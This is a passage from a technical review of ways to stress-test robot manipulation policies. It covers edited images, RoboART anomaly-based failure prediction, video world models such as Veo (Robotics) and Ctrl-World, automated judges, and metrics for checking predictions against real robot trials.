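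Here $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. The renderer uses the same blobs for every camera, so a brush added to the model has the same position in the scene in all views.

This advantage depends on how the brush gets into the model. Many methods edit 2D views of a splat and then fit the blobs to the edited views, which can make the views disagree again. *Look Before You Edit* (2026) shows an earlier method giving one figure a nose that appears only from some angles, and another figure two or three extra noses. Poor depth estimates between distant views caused these errors. Placing the cameras closer together for the edit gave more consistent results.

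A splat also has no weight or friction, but a robot needs objects it can push and grip. World Labs, which develops models that generate 3D worlds, describes a workflow with the simulation company Lightwheel that turns a 360° image into a splat and uses it as the setting in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. Engineers then add the robot, separate objects with physical properties, the task and the rule for scoring it. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) also moves VLA tests into simulation by translating real scenes, and NVIDIA's *SimFoundry* automates the generation of simulated scenes.

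SceniX, a robotics simulation company, joined World Labs in July 2026. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a real task as a simulation in which testers can vary appearance, clutter, object positions, physical properties, the robot's state and the camera viewpoint. To check a reconstruction, the company runs the same sequence of movements in simulation and on the real robot, then compares the images, the objects' motion and the outcomes.

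World Labs tested policies on a task in which a two-armed robot passes a cube from one gripper to the other. It ran 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones for each saved version of a policy, and half of each set used cube positions outside the training region. The company says the simulation preserved the policies' ranking and showed similar regions of success and failure. These are a vendor's own results, with only 50 real trials per condition. New cube positions are also a much narrower test than new objects or backgrounds.

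Building the scene takes most of the effort. World Labs has to capture the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task, and says that shape, weight and friction may still be uncertain. It doesn't report how long one reconstruction takes. As with SIMPLER's hand-built scenes, the effort is worthwhile when the scene is used for many trials of the same task. Editing a photograph is a much quicker way to test whether a policy can cope with a red tablecloth.

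## Predicting failure from the edited image alone

A robot policy often fails because a scene looks unlike anything in its training data, and an edited photograph is enough to measure that difference. RoboART measures it without moving or simulating a robot. It passes the edited pictures through the policy's network, compares the results with those for ordinary training pictures, and turns the share of unusual pictures into a predicted success rate.

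Majumdar and colleagues call this problem predictive red teaming. Red teaming means deliberately looking for conditions under which a system fails, and in predictive red teaming the tester must find them without running robot trials in the changed conditions. The tester starts with the policy $\pi$, its success rate in nominal scenes $R_{\text{nom}}$, and photographs from the start of nominal episodes. For each changed condition $f$, such as blue light or a raised table, the tester wants to predict the success rate $R_f$ and how harmful the condition is compared with the others. A ranking is enough to decide which demonstrations to collect next, but the tester needs the success rate to decide whether the robot can work in a blue-lit room.

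### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

A policy's network converts each camera image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses it to compute the robot's movements. For the diffusion policies in this study, the embedding also encodes the robot's joint readings and a marked point on the object to grasp. Two scenes that the policy treats alike should have similar embeddings, even if the pictures differ. For example, adding a person beside the table changes thousands of pixels, but the embedding may barely change if the policy has learned to ignore the background.

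Let $\phi_\pi(o)$ be the embedding of image $o$. RoboART finds the $k$ reference images from training whose embeddings are closest to it, a set written $N_k(o)$, and averages the cosine distances:

$$s_\pi(o) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(o)} \left(1 - \frac{\phi_\pi(o)\cdot\phi_\pi(o_i)}{\lVert\phi_\pi(o)\rVert\,\lVert\phi_\pi(o_i)\rVert}\right)$$

The distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The anomaly score, $s_\pi(o)$, is the average distance to the nearest neighbours. Using only the nearest neighbours makes sense because a training set contains many different arrangements of objects, and a new scene only has to resemble a few of them.

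### Turning distances into a success rate

RoboART treats a score as anomalous if it exceeds a threshold. It sets this threshold using validation images, a second group of nominal photographs that the researchers kept out of the policy's training. If these photographs were also used as reference images, each would be its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, and the threshold would be too low.

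With $n$ validation images, the threshold $\tau$ is the score at position

$$\lceil (n+1)\,R_{\text{nom}} \rceil$$

when the scores are in order from smallest to largest. RoboART then computes the anomaly rate $\alpha_f$, which is the share of edited images $S_f$ with a score above $\tau$, and subtracts it from one:

$$\alpha_f = \frac{\big|\{o \in S_f : s_\pi(o) > \tau\}\big|}{|S_f|}, \qquad \hat{R}_f = 1 - \alpha_f$$

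Suppose a policy succeeds in 65% of nominal rollouts and the tester has 100 validation images. Since $101 \times 0.65 = 65.65$, the threshold is the 66th smallest score, and 34 of the validation images score above it. The tester then edits 100 photographs to show a raised table. If 90 of them score above the threshold, the predicted success rate is 10%.

This way of choosing a threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives guarantees without assuming a particular distribution of scores. Here, a new nominal image is guaranteed to have at most a 35% chance of exceeding the threshold if it comes from the same source as the validation images. The guarantee doesn't cover edited images or how often the policy fails. Only robot trials can test the assumption that the policy fails more often when RoboART flags more images.

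The nominal success rate also has to be accurate. Majumdar and colleagues measured it in 30 trials per policy, and with that many trials, a 65% success rate has a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 79%. In the example with 100 validation images, that would put the threshold anywhere from the 48th to the 80th smallest score. An error in the threshold shifts the predictions for all conditions in the same direction, so it distorts the predicted success rates more than the ranking.

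### Twelve conditions on a real robot

Majumdar and colleagues tested RoboART using the left arm of a robot with two Kuka arms. A motion planner produced the training demonstrations, in which the robot grasped blocks, plush toys, small cans and artificial fruit, all on a pink mat under fixed lighting. They tested two policies, a standard diffusion policy and a hybrid. The hybrid picks a waypoint for a motion planner while the arm is far from any object, then generates the detailed movements itself once the arm is close. Each policy succeeded in about 65% of nominal trials.

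The researchers then ran both policies at least 20 times in each of the twelve conditions, more than 500 trials in all. They scored RoboART's ranking with Spearman's correlation. If $d_f$ is the difference between a condition's predicted and actual rank, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_f d_f^2}{12\,(12^2-1)}$$

which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. To score the predicted success rates, they averaged the errors:

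$$\frac{1}{12}\sum_f \big|R_f - \hat{R}_f\big|$$

The correlation was 0.8 for the hybrid policy and 0.7 for the standard one, so the predicted rank of a typical condition was off by two or three places. The mean errors were 0.10 and 0.19, respectively. For the hybrid policy, RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table height would hurt performance most, coloured light and coloured mats would hurt it moderately, and added objects or a nearby person would hurt it very little. The sharp contrast between the table height and the person also appeared in the real trials. This contrast would have been hard to guess, because the training set varied the objects' positions on the table but never included someone standing so close.

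RoboART also correctly predicted that blue light and the changed table height would harm the standard policy more than the hybrid one. A measure of how much the images had changed couldn't have shown this, because both policies received the same edited images. However, the table-height edit also recoloured the mat, so some images may have been flagged as anomalous because of their colour rather than the new height.

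Majumdar and colleagues describe these errors as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That is fair for a single condition but generous for an average over twelve. Random variation in 20 trials and 100 edited images would produce a mean error of only about 0.10, even at a true success rate of 50%, where that variation is largest. Chance could therefore explain much of the hybrid policy's error, but not the standard policy's error of 0.19.

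The correlation also depends on $k$ and the number of reference images. Across the settings tested, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the standard policy. The main results used settings that were among the best, but a tester with no robot trials to compare against wouldn't know to choose them. Fixing $k$ at 1 in advance would have given correlations of 0.69 to 0.76 for the hybrid policy and 0.55 to 0.63 for the standard one. Those correlations are still useful for deciding what to test first.

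### Replacing the edited images with real ones

A wrong prediction can come from a poor edit or from the assumption that unfamiliar scenes lead to failure. To separate these causes, Majumdar and colleagues repeated the predictions with real photographs taken at the start of the trials in each changed condition.

| | Hybrid policy | Standard diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
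| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Mean error, edited images | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Mean error, real images | 0.20 | 0.21 |

For both policies, predictions from real photographs had a mean error at least as high as predictions from edited images. Poor edits therefore probably did not cause most of the errors, and better image editors alone would probably not make the method much more accurate. The main weakness seems to be that an unfamiliar first image does not reliably predict a failed rollout.

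The comparison is rough because it used only about 20 real photographs per condition, against 100 edited ones, and fewer images add noise. With twelve conditions, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.9, so the differences between 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 mean little. The doubling of the hybrid policy's mean error is harder to attribute to noise, since using fewer images would raise the error expected from chance only from about 0.10 to 0.13. Faults in the edits may have happened to offset faults in the anomaly scores.

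The researchers also had to adjust the threshold for the standard policy by hand, because the usual rule flagged most of the real photographs from the changed conditions. They entered a nominal success rate of 80% instead of the measured 65%, which moved the threshold from the 47th smallest of the 70 validation scores to the 57th. They suspect that 70 images were too few for this policy's embedding, which has more than 260,000 numbers, compared with 512 for the hybrid policy's. A tester without robot results might notice that RoboART was flagging nearly everything, but couldn't tell whether the threshold was wrong or the policy really was that fragile.

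### Collecting data where the policy is weakest

The ranking can guide retraining even if the predicted success rates are somewhat inaccurate. For the hybrid policy, the three conditions predicted to be worst were blue light, a blue mat and the changed table height. Majumdar and colleagues collected about an hour of demonstrations in each, or roughly 100 grasps, and continued training the policy on a mixture of 80% old data and 20% new. Success in those three conditions rose to between two and seven times its earlier level. It also rose to between two and five times its earlier level under the other coloured lights and on the other coloured mats, for which they had collected no new demonstrations.

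These are large gains for about three hours of data, but a low starting rate, as here, makes such multiples look more impressive. The untrained conditions were also similar to the trained ones, since they were red and green versions of the same changes. The policy improved in nominal scenes too, so some of the gain may have come from more training in general. Showing the value of choosing the worst conditions would have required a second policy, retrained on the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions.

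*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports a similar result with the shapes of objects. Deformed shapes found in simulation cut a real arm's success rate from 90% to as low as 22.5%. Further training on individual shapes brought success on them back up to as much as 90%.

The condition where a policy succeeds least often isn't always the best one to collect data for. A policy may improve quickly with a few demonstrations under blue light but hardly at all with a hundred more at a new table height. In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated how much each kind of data would help. They trained policies on different amounts of the existing data for a factor, or for a pair of factors, fitted a curve to the results and extended it to larger amounts. In five simulated tasks with 100 additional demonstrations,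 this approach gave an average success rate of 66.9%. Collecting all 100 for the factor with the lowest success rate gave 58.5%, only slightly better than the 55.4% from dividing them equally among the factors.

Zha and colleagues also tried building the curves without any rollouts. They replaced the success rate with the similarity between embeddings of the first images from training and those from the target environment, much as in RoboART. In simulation, data chosen this way beat all three simpler strategies in five of six comparisons. With the VLA $\pi_0$ on a real robot, the similarity identified the most useful pair of factors in two of three tasks, though it didn't always rank the rest correctly. The method saves robot time but still takes computing time, because it requires training a policy for each point on each curve. It also uses real photographs of the target environment, and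 it is an open question whether edited ones would work as well.

### When unfamiliar scenes succeed and familiar ones fail

RoboART can predict a success rate correctly while being wrong about many individual images. Let $A$ stand for "the image is anomalous" and $F$ for "the rollout fails". Then

$$\hat{R}_f - R_f = P(F \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ and not } F)$$

The predicted failure rate is correct when familiar scenes where the policy fails are as common as unfamiliar scenes where it succeeds. The chosen threshold makes the two roughly equal in nominal scenes, but they may not stay equal after an edit.

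Suppose RoboART flags 35 of 100 nominal scenes. The policy succeeds in 20 of those and fails in 20 of the other 65. It therefore fails 35 times, as predicted, but 40 of the 100 individual predictions are wrong. Now suppose that, with a red cloth on the table, RoboART flags 50 of 100 scenes. If the policy succeeds in 25 of those and fails in only 5 of the rest, the true success rate is 70% and the predicted rate is 50%. A tester should therefore use the anomaly rate to assess a whole condition, not to pick out single flagged images as likely failures. The control on real photographs could have shown how often individual flags were right, since each photograph came from a trial with a known outcome, but Majumdar and colleagues report the results only by condition.

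Both kinds of error are common in practice. *EqC* (2026), a paper on detecting failures while a robot is working, points out that an adaptable policy may handle an unfamiliar scene without help, and that rollouts in ordinary scenes often fail because an object slips, something blocks the camera or small control errors add up.

We still have good reason to expect distance to be connected with failure. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) describes a controller that learns no policy. At each step, it finds the demonstration images most similar to the current one and combines the movements that followed them. It succeeded in 91.7% of rollouts on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark behind LIBERO-Plus. Trained VLAs' movements on LIBERO also stayed close to demonstrated ones. If policies largely reproduce nearby demonstrations, they should be more likely to fail in scenes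 that have no close match among the demonstrations.

But the same controller succeeded in 82.4% of rollouts on a sample of the changed scenes in LIBERO-Plus, and its success rate dropped less than that of any of the nine VLAs in the comparison. A changed background can move an image away from every demonstration without changing which ones are nearest, so the retrieved movements are still suitable. RoboART measures only how far away the neighbours are, not whether their movements would work in the new scene.

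Embeddings can also be unreliable. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, the embeddings of $\pi_0$ collapsed into one cluster per task. Retrieval based on them succeeded in only 17.9% of rollouts, compared with 86.9% using the embeddings from before fine-tuning, although $\pi_0$ itself succeeded in 71.9%. An anomaly score based on such embeddings might hardly respond to a change within a task. Grachev and colleagues check, without rollouts, whether images with similar embeddings also lead to similar movements in the demonstrations. The collapsed embeddings scored 0.55 on this check, and all the others they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.88. A tester could run it before using a policy's embeddings to predict failures.

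Image classifiers present the same difficulty. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) used almost the same threshold, but applied it to the classifier's confidence instead of the distance. Their estimates of accuracy on new kinds of images were two to four times closer to the true values than those of earlier methods. They also proved that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Even complete knowledge of the training data and the new images isn't enough, because the correct answer for the same image may have changed, as with the full and empty bottles.

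Later work on robots often adds a second source of information. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses a vision-language model to discard harmless anomalies. This may work well for a poster on the wall, but a change in table height would be harder to judge, because its effect depends on the policy and isn't obvious from the picture. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026), Zhao, Chen and colleagues use the embeddings from the start of a run only to keep their test scenes varied. They test for failure by running the policy four times in each scene in a simulator.

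### What happens after the first image

Many failures begin after the first image. In an experiment in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), a robot had to put an apple-like object into a bowl. It succeeded in 56% of 25 undisturbed runs and in fewer than half when the researchers interfered, for instance by shaking the bowl or removing it as the arm approached. The drop is small for so few runs, but no analysis of the first image could have predicted it, because the bowl was still in place at that point.

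A policy's own movements can also lead to failure. *RoboRecover* (2026) compares rollouts from the usual starting state with rollouts that resume partway through, after earlier movements have changed the scene. On LIBERO, all six policies succeeded in at least 85% of rollouts from the usual start, but none succeeded in more than 64.4% from the later states. Two policies could therefore look equally safe at the start of an episode but differ greatly in how well they recover from a clumsy grasp.

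Majumdar and colleagues suggest editing images from several moments in each episode. This would add close-up views of the grasp, where a slightly wrong height matters most. However, the images would still come from nominal episodes, in which the arm moved as it does in an ordinary scene, so they wouldn't show where the arm would go if the raised table caused it to close the gripper too early.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes FIPER, which monitors a policy while the robot runs. It raises an alarm only if the images are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed movements are also highly uncertain over a short period. Requiring both should prevent many false alarms from harmless changes, such as a new tablecloth. A tester could apply part of this method to an edited first image by running a diffusion policy on it many times and measuring how much the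 proposed movements differ. The rest requires later images, which must come from a real robot, a physics simulator or a video world model.

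## Running the policy inside a video world model

A video world model can show whether the policy will steer towards the pink brush or the banana, which an edited first picture can't. It generates the camera images that would follow from the policy's commands, about a second at a time, until it has produced a video of the whole attempt.

### The loop, round by round

A rollout starts with the edited pictures from all the cameras, $o_0$, and the rewritten instruction, $l$. The policy $\pi$ takes both and returns a chunk of $H$ movement commands. The world model $W$ takes the pictures and the commands and generates the frames for the same period. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Ctrl-World*, write one round as

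$$a_{t+1:t+H} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, l), \qquad o_{t+1:t+H} \sim W(\cdot \mid o_t, a_{t+1:t+H})$$

where $a$ stands for commands and $o$ for camera images. The last generated images, $o_{t+H}$, go back to the policy, which returns the next chunk, and the loop repeats until time runs out. A person or a vision-language model then examines the video and decides whether the brush ended up in the bowl.

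When the gripper closes on the brush, the world model generates frames like those that followed similar commands in its training videos, without calculating forces.

There is also no arm to take joint readings from, so the computer has to calculate the robot's pose from the commands. On a real robot, the calculated pose can differ from the measured one. If the gripper catches on the rim of the bowl, the joint readings show that the arm has stopped short, but the calculated pose is the one the arm would have reached without the bowl.

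### How small errors grow

The initial edit may be faulty, the generated frames may not follow the commands, and the judge may misread the video. Faults in the generated frames are the hardest to contain because each batch of frames is the starting point for the next. Suppose each round shifts the brush by $\delta$ and enlarges any existing error by a fraction $\lambda$. After $n$ rounds the error is

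$$e_n = \delta\,\frac{(1+\lambda)^n - 1}{\lambda}$$

With $\delta = 1$ mm and $\lambda = 0.1$, the brush is about 1 cm out of place after 8 rounds, 6 cm after 20 and 44 cm after 40. The numbers are only illustrative, but this kind of error growth is why a model that works well for a few seconds may be useless over a full minute.

The policy also reacts to these faults. If the brush drifts left, the policy follows it, making a movement it wouldn't have made at the real table. The same policy can therefore issue different commands in different world models, as *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) points out.

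In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the picture quality of several video models over 40 seconds. Videos from general-purpose models often started out plausible, but then the viewpoint drifted, objects lost their identity and false texture built up. A convincing short clip is therefore weak evidence that a model can support a long rollout.

### Veo (Robotics)

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, from Google DeepMind, starts from Veo 2, a latent diffusion model. One network compresses video into a much smaller set of numbers. A second generates new video in that compressed form by removing noise step by step, much as a diffusion policy generates movements. The model then converts the result back into frames.

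The researchers then fine-tuned Veo 2 on a large set of robot recordings covering many tasks and scenes. The resulting model, Veo (Robotics), takes the current image and a sequence of future robot poses, and generates the images that should accompany those poses. It tiles the overhead, side and two wrist views in a single frame and generates them together.

The policy outputs movements in one-second chunks at 50 commands per second, so an eight-second episode covers 400 commands. If the policy uses each chunk in full, an episode takes eight rounds of the loop. People then mark each video as a success or a failure. The nominal tests ran eight versions of the policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, which produced 640 videos. That is about 85 minutes of footage, a manageable amount to watch.

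### Three other designs

*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) introduced the system now called WorldGym. WorldGym, Ctrl-World and GigaWorld-1 each differ from Veo (Robotics) in almost every design choice.

| | Veo (Robotics) | Ctrl-World | WorldGym | GigaWorld-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the actions | Future robot poses | Arm poses, one for each frame | Raw command values | A drawing of the gripper's pose; camera rays for the wrist views |
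| Camera views | Four, tiled | Three, generated together | One | Three |
| Images used as context | The current one | The current one and seven from the past | About nine recent frames worked best | The first frame throughout, plus later history |
| Episode length | 8 seconds | Over 20 seconds | 40 frames in its Bridge robot tests | 40 seconds in picture-quality tests |
| Scoring | People | People | GPT-4o | People and a fine-tuned vision-language model |

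How the actions are encoded matters because a world model that ignores them may show a successful grasp whatever the policy does. Quevedo and colleagues tested two encodings with squares moving around a grid. Encoding the velocities as text worked for one square but lost precision with three, while raw numbers remained accurate.

In Ctrl-World, each generated frame draws on the arm pose for that moment through a mechanism called cross-attention. Guo and colleagues removed this link and replayed recorded commands for ten seconds. PSNR, a measure of pixel similarity in decibels, fell from 19.18 to 15.69 in the wrist view, so the squared error rose by a factor of about

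$$10^{(19.18-15.69)/10} \approx 2.2$$

Ma and colleagues found that cross-attention barely helped in their comparison. It scored 0.162 for how closely the arm followed the recorded path, against 0.158 for a model that received no actions. Drawing the pose as an image aligned with the video's pixels raised the score to 0.353. Ctrl-World may have avoided the problem by linking each pose to its own frame, but the two groups also used different video models, so we can't tell from these results which method is best.

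Memory helps a model redraw objects that leave the picture and come back, as they often do in a wrist camera's view. Ctrl-World keeps seven past frames, one to two seconds apart, and labels each with the arm's pose, so it can use an earlier frame from a similar position. Removing this memory increased the squared error over ten seconds by only about 8% in the wrist view and 12% in the external view, though errors have more time to build up in longer rollouts. In WorldGym, nine frames of context gave more accurate arm movements than 19, so more memory isn't always better. GigaWorld-1 permanently keeps a copy of the first frame, which should suit edited scenes because that frame contains the only picture of the brush that a tester has checked.

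Generating several camera views helps a world model show contact. In Guo and colleagues' examples, the robot failed to move a green towel or grasp a red bowl in videos from models that generated only an external view, while the version with a wrist view matched the recorded outcome. A model that generates only an external view also can't supply the wrist images that some policies need.

Slow generation limits how many scenes a tester can try. Generating one frame at a time is slow and lets errors build up, so WorldGym generates frames in blocks. The Veo study lists faster generation among the improvements still needed.

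Researchers have also run policies in WorldGym from altered first frames. The project page shows, for example, a scene with a computer beside a carrot and another with a radish in place of the carrot. Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *WorldGym* that policies had trouble distinguishing shapes and that misleading pictures of objects could distract them. According to an unsigned online summary of the paper, the image editor was Nano Banana, which the Veo study also used.

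### A new object is new to the world model too

The policy has never handled the pink brush, and the robot recordings used to fine-tune the world model may not contain a similar one. The world model still has to predict how the brush turns in the gripper, how it looks from each wrist camera and what happens when its handle hits the bowl. Fine-tuning teaches the model how the robot's arms look and move, but only with the objects and rooms in the recordings. Pretraining on web video is meant to supply the rest, but that video probably shows many brushes in human hands and few, if any, in an ALOHA 2 gripper.

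Ma and colleagues warn that training on robot recordings alone can gradually erase this general knowledge. When they added general videos of physical events to the robot recordings, the average of seven quality measures rose from 0.565 to 0.614. Almost all of the gain came from photometric consistency, which measures how steady the picture is. The average of the other six measures stayed at about 0.61 to 0.62. But they also found that world models with steadier pictures tended to do worse at reproducing real outcomes, partly because a completely still video scores well on photometric consistency. The test scenes also resembled the robot recordings, so this experiment is weak evidence about unfamiliar objects.

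Larger pretrained models don't necessarily do better either. In the same study, a general video model with 22 billion parameters scored below one with 5 billion, and the best baseline was pretrained on data that included robotics and driving.

If the world model also gets worse in the edited scene, the tester can't attribute the whole drop in success to the policy. Suppose the policy would really succeed in 60% of both nominal and edited scenes. If the world model correctly shows 90% of the successes with the banana but only 60% of those with the brush, and never turns a failure into a success, the measured rates are

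$$0.60 \times 0.90 = 54\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.60 \times 0.60 = 36\%$$

The policy would seem to have lost a third of its successes even though it handles both objects equally well. Comparing policies in the same edited scenes removes only some of this error. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), an overview of video research, warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that enters new situations or exploits a fault in the video.

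A tester can check the world model separately by steering the gripper with scripted commands. Quevedo and colleagues moved the gripper along one direction at a time to see whether the generated video matched the commands. In the edited scene, the brush should stay still when the gripper moves clear of it, and a careful grasp should pick it up. If a person choosing each command still can't pick up the brush, the tester can learn very little from the policy's failures with it. The check is worth repeating for each new object because, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, Ctrl-World's performance is sensitive to the initial images.

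### Scoring by people or by a model

A vision-language model can score thousands of videos overnight, but it also makes mistakes. Quevedo and colleagues gave GPT-4o a sample of frames and the instruction, and asked whether the robot had completed the task. On recordings of a real robot, it recognised 81% of the successes and rarely accepted a failure. If a judge recognises a share $h$ of successes and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of failures, a true success rate $s$ becomes

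$$\hat{s} = h\,s + f\,(1-s)$$

With $h = 0.81$ and $f = 0$, a true rate of 60% appears as 49%. This wouldn't change the ranking of policies if the judge had the same error rates for all of them. But the judge may recognise a banana in a bowl more reliably than an unfamiliar brush, which would make the edited scene look harder than it is. The recordings in this check were real, so they didn't contain the faults of generated video.

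*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* repeats WorldGym's tests with a newer judge, Claude Opus 5.5, on 17 tasks with ten starting images each. The judge receives only frames 0, 20 and 40. If a brush jumps into the gripper between frames 20 and 40, the three frames can still look like a normal grasp, and a better judge wouldn't fix this.

Repeating the question doesn't help with that problem. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which uses WorldGym to train policies, takes the majority of five judgements. The majority would be correct about 95% of the time if each judgement were independently correct 81% of the time, but all five may be wrong for the same reason, because the gripper hides the brush or the sampled frames miss the jump.

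Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model to reproduce human scores from 0 to 3, which rate both the quality of a generated video and whether its outcome matches the real one. The model received two frames per second from three cameras. It matched the human score exactly on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos. A weighted kappa of 0.73, which corrects for chance agreement, suggests good agreement rather than the near-perfect agreement they report. These scores assess the world model, whereas a stress test must measure whether the policy completed the task.

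An untrained vision-language model judged physics poorly. Its ratings of contact, friction and similar features correlated at −0.11 with the human scores. For edited scenes, it makes sense to have people score the first batch for each kind of change, and to use an automatic judge only where its scores agree with theirs.

### When something impossible happens on screen

The object that appeared from nowhere in the Veo study appeared during contact, and WorldGym also made errors during contact. In one of its videos an orange vanished, and in another an object turned into a different one. Quevedo and colleagues suspect that robot recordings contain too few frames of contact relative to those of the arm moving freely. Guo and colleagues describe objects snapping into the gripper before it touches them, which they associate with using only one camera.

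A tester can still use the part of such a video that comes before the fault. If the policy steers to the banana about two seconds in and an extra object appears at six seconds, the video is still evidence that the policy chose the wrong object. If the brush jumps into the gripper, the grasp and anything that depended on it don't count. A tester can therefore keep the judgement about which object the policy approached and mark the final result as invalid.

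Invalid videos need their own category in the results. Suppose 80 rollouts give 30 successes, 34 failures and 16 invalid videos. The success rate among the valid ones is 47%, but the rate for all 80 could be anywhere between

$$\frac{30}{80} = 37.5\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{30+16}{80} = 57.5\%$$

Dropping the invalid videos may bias the result because the faults that make them invalid often occur during contact. A policy that never reaches the brush produces valid videos of failure, while one that grasps it gives the world model more opportunities to produce a fault. The tester should report the number of invalid videos for each policy and each kind of change, and compare it with the number in unedited scenes.

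Rerunning a scene with different random noise can show whether a fault was a one-off. It reveals less about the policy, because policies tend to behave much the same way from the same starting images and instruction, as Guo and colleagues found. Once the fault is understood, additional rollouts are more useful on new scenes.

### What a short episode leaves out

A time limit can cause a slow success to be counted as a failure. If a red cloth slows the policy so that the banana would take nine seconds to reach the bowl, an eight-second video ends before the task is complete. The cloth then seems more damaging than it would on a robot with no time limit. Testers should apply the same limit to nominal and edited scenes, and count unfinished attempts separately from those in which the robot drops the banana or picks up the wrong object.

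Short episodes also leave little time for a second attempt. Guo and colleagues observed that policies on a real robot often keep trying after a missed grasp. Ctrl-World's 20 rounds leave more time for retries, but its videos sometimes don't show them. The Veo researchers describe consistent rollouts of a minute or more, across several views, as a future goal.

For a longer task, a tester can start separate rollouts from photographs taken at different stages. If a task has three stages and the policy succeeds in 80% of rollouts at each, multiplying the rates gives an overall success rate of 51%. This estimate is probably too optimistic if the photographs come from tidy demonstrations. In the *RoboRecover* experiments, policies did much worse when they resumed from scenes that earlier movements had changed. Photographs taken partway through the policy's own attempts, including clumsy ones,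 make better starting points.

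## Checking predictions against real robots

A policy that succeeds in 40% of its rollouts in a video world model may do much better or much worse on a real robot. To check the world model's predictions, researchers run the same policies from the same starting scenes in the world model and in a reference environment, usually the real robot, then compare the success rates. Some studies save time by using a physics simulator as the reference.

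### Two measures of agreement

Suppose $n$ policies have real success rates $R_i^{\text{real}}$ and predicted rates $R_i^{\text{pred}}$. Pearson correlation measures how close these pairs come to lying on a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i^{\text{real}} - \bar R^{\text{real}})(R_i^{\text{pred}} - \bar R^{\text{pred}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i^{\text{real}} - \bar R^{\text{real}})^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i (R_i^{\text{pred}} - \bar R^{\text{pred}})^2}}$$

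The bars denote averages over the policies. The value is 1 if all the points lie on a rising line, −1 if they all lie on a falling line, and about 0 if there is no linear trend.

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which Li and colleagues used for SIMPLER, measures how serious the ranking errors are. For each policy, the tester finds the others that the predictions rank on the wrong side of it and notes the largest real difference in success. The MMRV is the average of these differences:

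$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{j}\ \big|R_i^{\text{real}} - R_j^{\text{real}}\big|\cdot \mathbb{1}\Big[(R_i^{\text{pred}} < R_j^{\text{pred}}) \neq (R_i^{\text{real}} < R_j^{\text{real}})\Big]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the predicted order of two policies differs from their order in the real trials, and 0 otherwise. Swapping two policies that are 40 points apart adds far more to the MMRV than swapping two that are one point apart.

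Here is an invented example with three policies:

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The predictions rank C above B, although B is really 0.10 better. The largest violation is therefore 0 for A and 0.10 for both B and C:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{0 + 0.10 + 0.10}{3} \approx 0.067, \qquad r = \frac{0.0267}{\sqrt{0.0467 \times 0.0217}} \approx 0.84$$

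The predictions are 0.25 too low on average, even though the correlation and the MMRV both look good. If every prediction were exactly 0.25 too low, both metrics would be perfect, with a correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0. A factory that requires 70% success would still reject policy A based on its predicted success rate, although the policy actually succeeds 80% of the time.

A low MMRV supports using the predictions to choose between policies, since any ranking mistakes are likely to lose little real success. A high Pearson correlation supports judgements about relative differences, for example that a red cloth lowers a policy's success about twice as much as a soft toy does. NVIDIA reports both measures for SimFoundry because correlation doesn't directly test the ranking. Deciding whether a policy is good enough to use requires accurate success rates, which neither measure checks, so the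 tester also needs the average gap between predicted and real success.

The MMRV can also look good just because the policies have similar success rates on real robots. It can't exceed the largest difference between any two of those rates, so if all the policies succeed between 5% and 10% of the time, even a random ranking scores 0.05 or better.

### Real trials of the Veo predictions

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* includes more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately across the 80 nominal combinations of scene and instruction, which were drawn from five tasks. Its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were too low.

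The researchers then tested five of the policies on real robots in rebuilt versions of the edited scenes, which had a coloured cloth as a new background, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to handle. For the policy that had done best in nominal scenes, the simulator predicted that toys of either size would reduce the success rate least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object most. The real trials supported this order, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a Pearson correlation of 0.86. The predicted success rates were again too low.

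In many of the failures with new objects, the policy went for a more familiar object instead, as it did with the pink brush. More demonstrations of difficult grasps would do little to fix this.

The researchers also compared the five policies with one another under each kind of change. Predicted and real success rates correlated strongly, especially for backgrounds and added toys. The comparison was less informative for new objects because every policy had a low success rate with them, leaving little difference between policies to predict.

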